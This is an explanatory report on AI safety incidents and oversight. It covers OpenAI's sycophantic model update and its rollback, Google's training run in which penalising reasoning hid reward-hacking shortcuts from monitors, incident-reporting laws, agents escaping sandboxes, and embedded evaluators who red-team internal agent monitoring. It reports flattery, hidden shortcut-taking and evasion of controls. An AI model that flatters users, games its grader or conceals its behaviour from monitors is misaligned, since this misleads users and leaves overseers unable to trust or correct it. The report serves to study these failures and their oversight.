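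OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. In one stage of training, the model writes answers and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the part of the score that kept flattery in check.

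The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured flattery. A small group of users had tried it and liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favorable results and released it.

Testing the update on more people would only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong conclusion, because flattery was part of what users liked. The release also took only about a day, which was too fast for users to give a useful warning. The problem became clear to OpenAI two days later.

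Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for flattery to its release process, promised to let behavior problems block a release even when the numbers looked good, and planned to let some volunteers try future updates early. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a computer outage (Willison (2025)).

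Some of these lessons should apply to stronger AI. Changes that seem harmless on their own can do damage together, and people's approval is a poor measure of whether a system serves their interests. But the recovery was easy for reasons that might not hold for a stronger system. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, the model did nothing to prevent its replacement, and OpenAI still had the old version. Even so, restoring it could not undo what people had already done on the flattering model's advice.

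### Google's misplaced penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work.

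*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's full report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its answers that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

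Google found this by going back to a small training run that was not part of any product. It compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In the second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

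This failure did little harm and taught a useful lesson. The lesson seems to hold for more than one company's models, since researchers at OpenAI had published a similar result in 2025. But knowing about the effect had not prevented the accident. Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it could recognize them in the answers. If a stronger model took shortcuts that nobody could recognize, the same comparison would not reveal them. Baum proposes that under a safe method, more training should make a system safer, but in Google's run, more training made the model look safer while its behavior got worse.

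Reports of improvement need the same caution. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence that developers are learning from earlier models' failures if the testers checked the work itself, but much weaker evidence if they relied on the models to admit cheating.

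### Reporting AI incidents

AI has only parts of the system with which aviation turns one accident into a correction for every aircraft of the same type.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

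The California law mostly covers harm that has already happened. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law therefore leaves out many near misses, which are what developers most need to share if a full-scale accident might be irreversible. The reports are also confidential, and the anonymous summaries that the state is due to publish from 2027 may not contain enough detail for another company to find the same fault in its own models.

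Companies may also keep an incident to themselves for a long time. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorized actions. OpenAI had apparently known about one of these incidents for many months before the public did.

The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The two governments are less likely to learn much from it about what causes incidents, because a government that reported one in detail would reveal what its AI can do. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

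### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look for faults that a company has missed or would rather not report. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, nearly the same access as its employees have. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

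There is already some evidence that access helps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one from each of the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, ran the test and found several gaps. For example, OpenAI was not monitoring one major kind of training run when they began. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

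These evaluators have less independence and power than bank examiners. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who have government authority. AI companies chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the agreements, so evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to be tactful. Evaluators also cannot order a company to fix what they find, or make its competitors check for the same fault.

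### Waiting before building the next model

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require some of these arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

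The wait would give people time to learn about a model before its faults could affect its successor. It would last three to four times as long as the researchers from METR and Redwood took to find the gaps at OpenAI. But some harms take longer to appear. In the trial of the hepatitis drug fialuridine, the first patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week. A 60-day wait would have ended before then, and a 90-day wait might have too.

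David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is understandable because Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, although the rules would restrict it too. Waiting could also let foreign competitors catch up. If they did not wait, and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three models.

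Regulators would also have to decide which models count as much stronger. If the threshold were too high, a company could make several smaller improvements without having to wait. A longer wait would reveal more of the slow faults, but not how a model would behave if it had enough power to take over.
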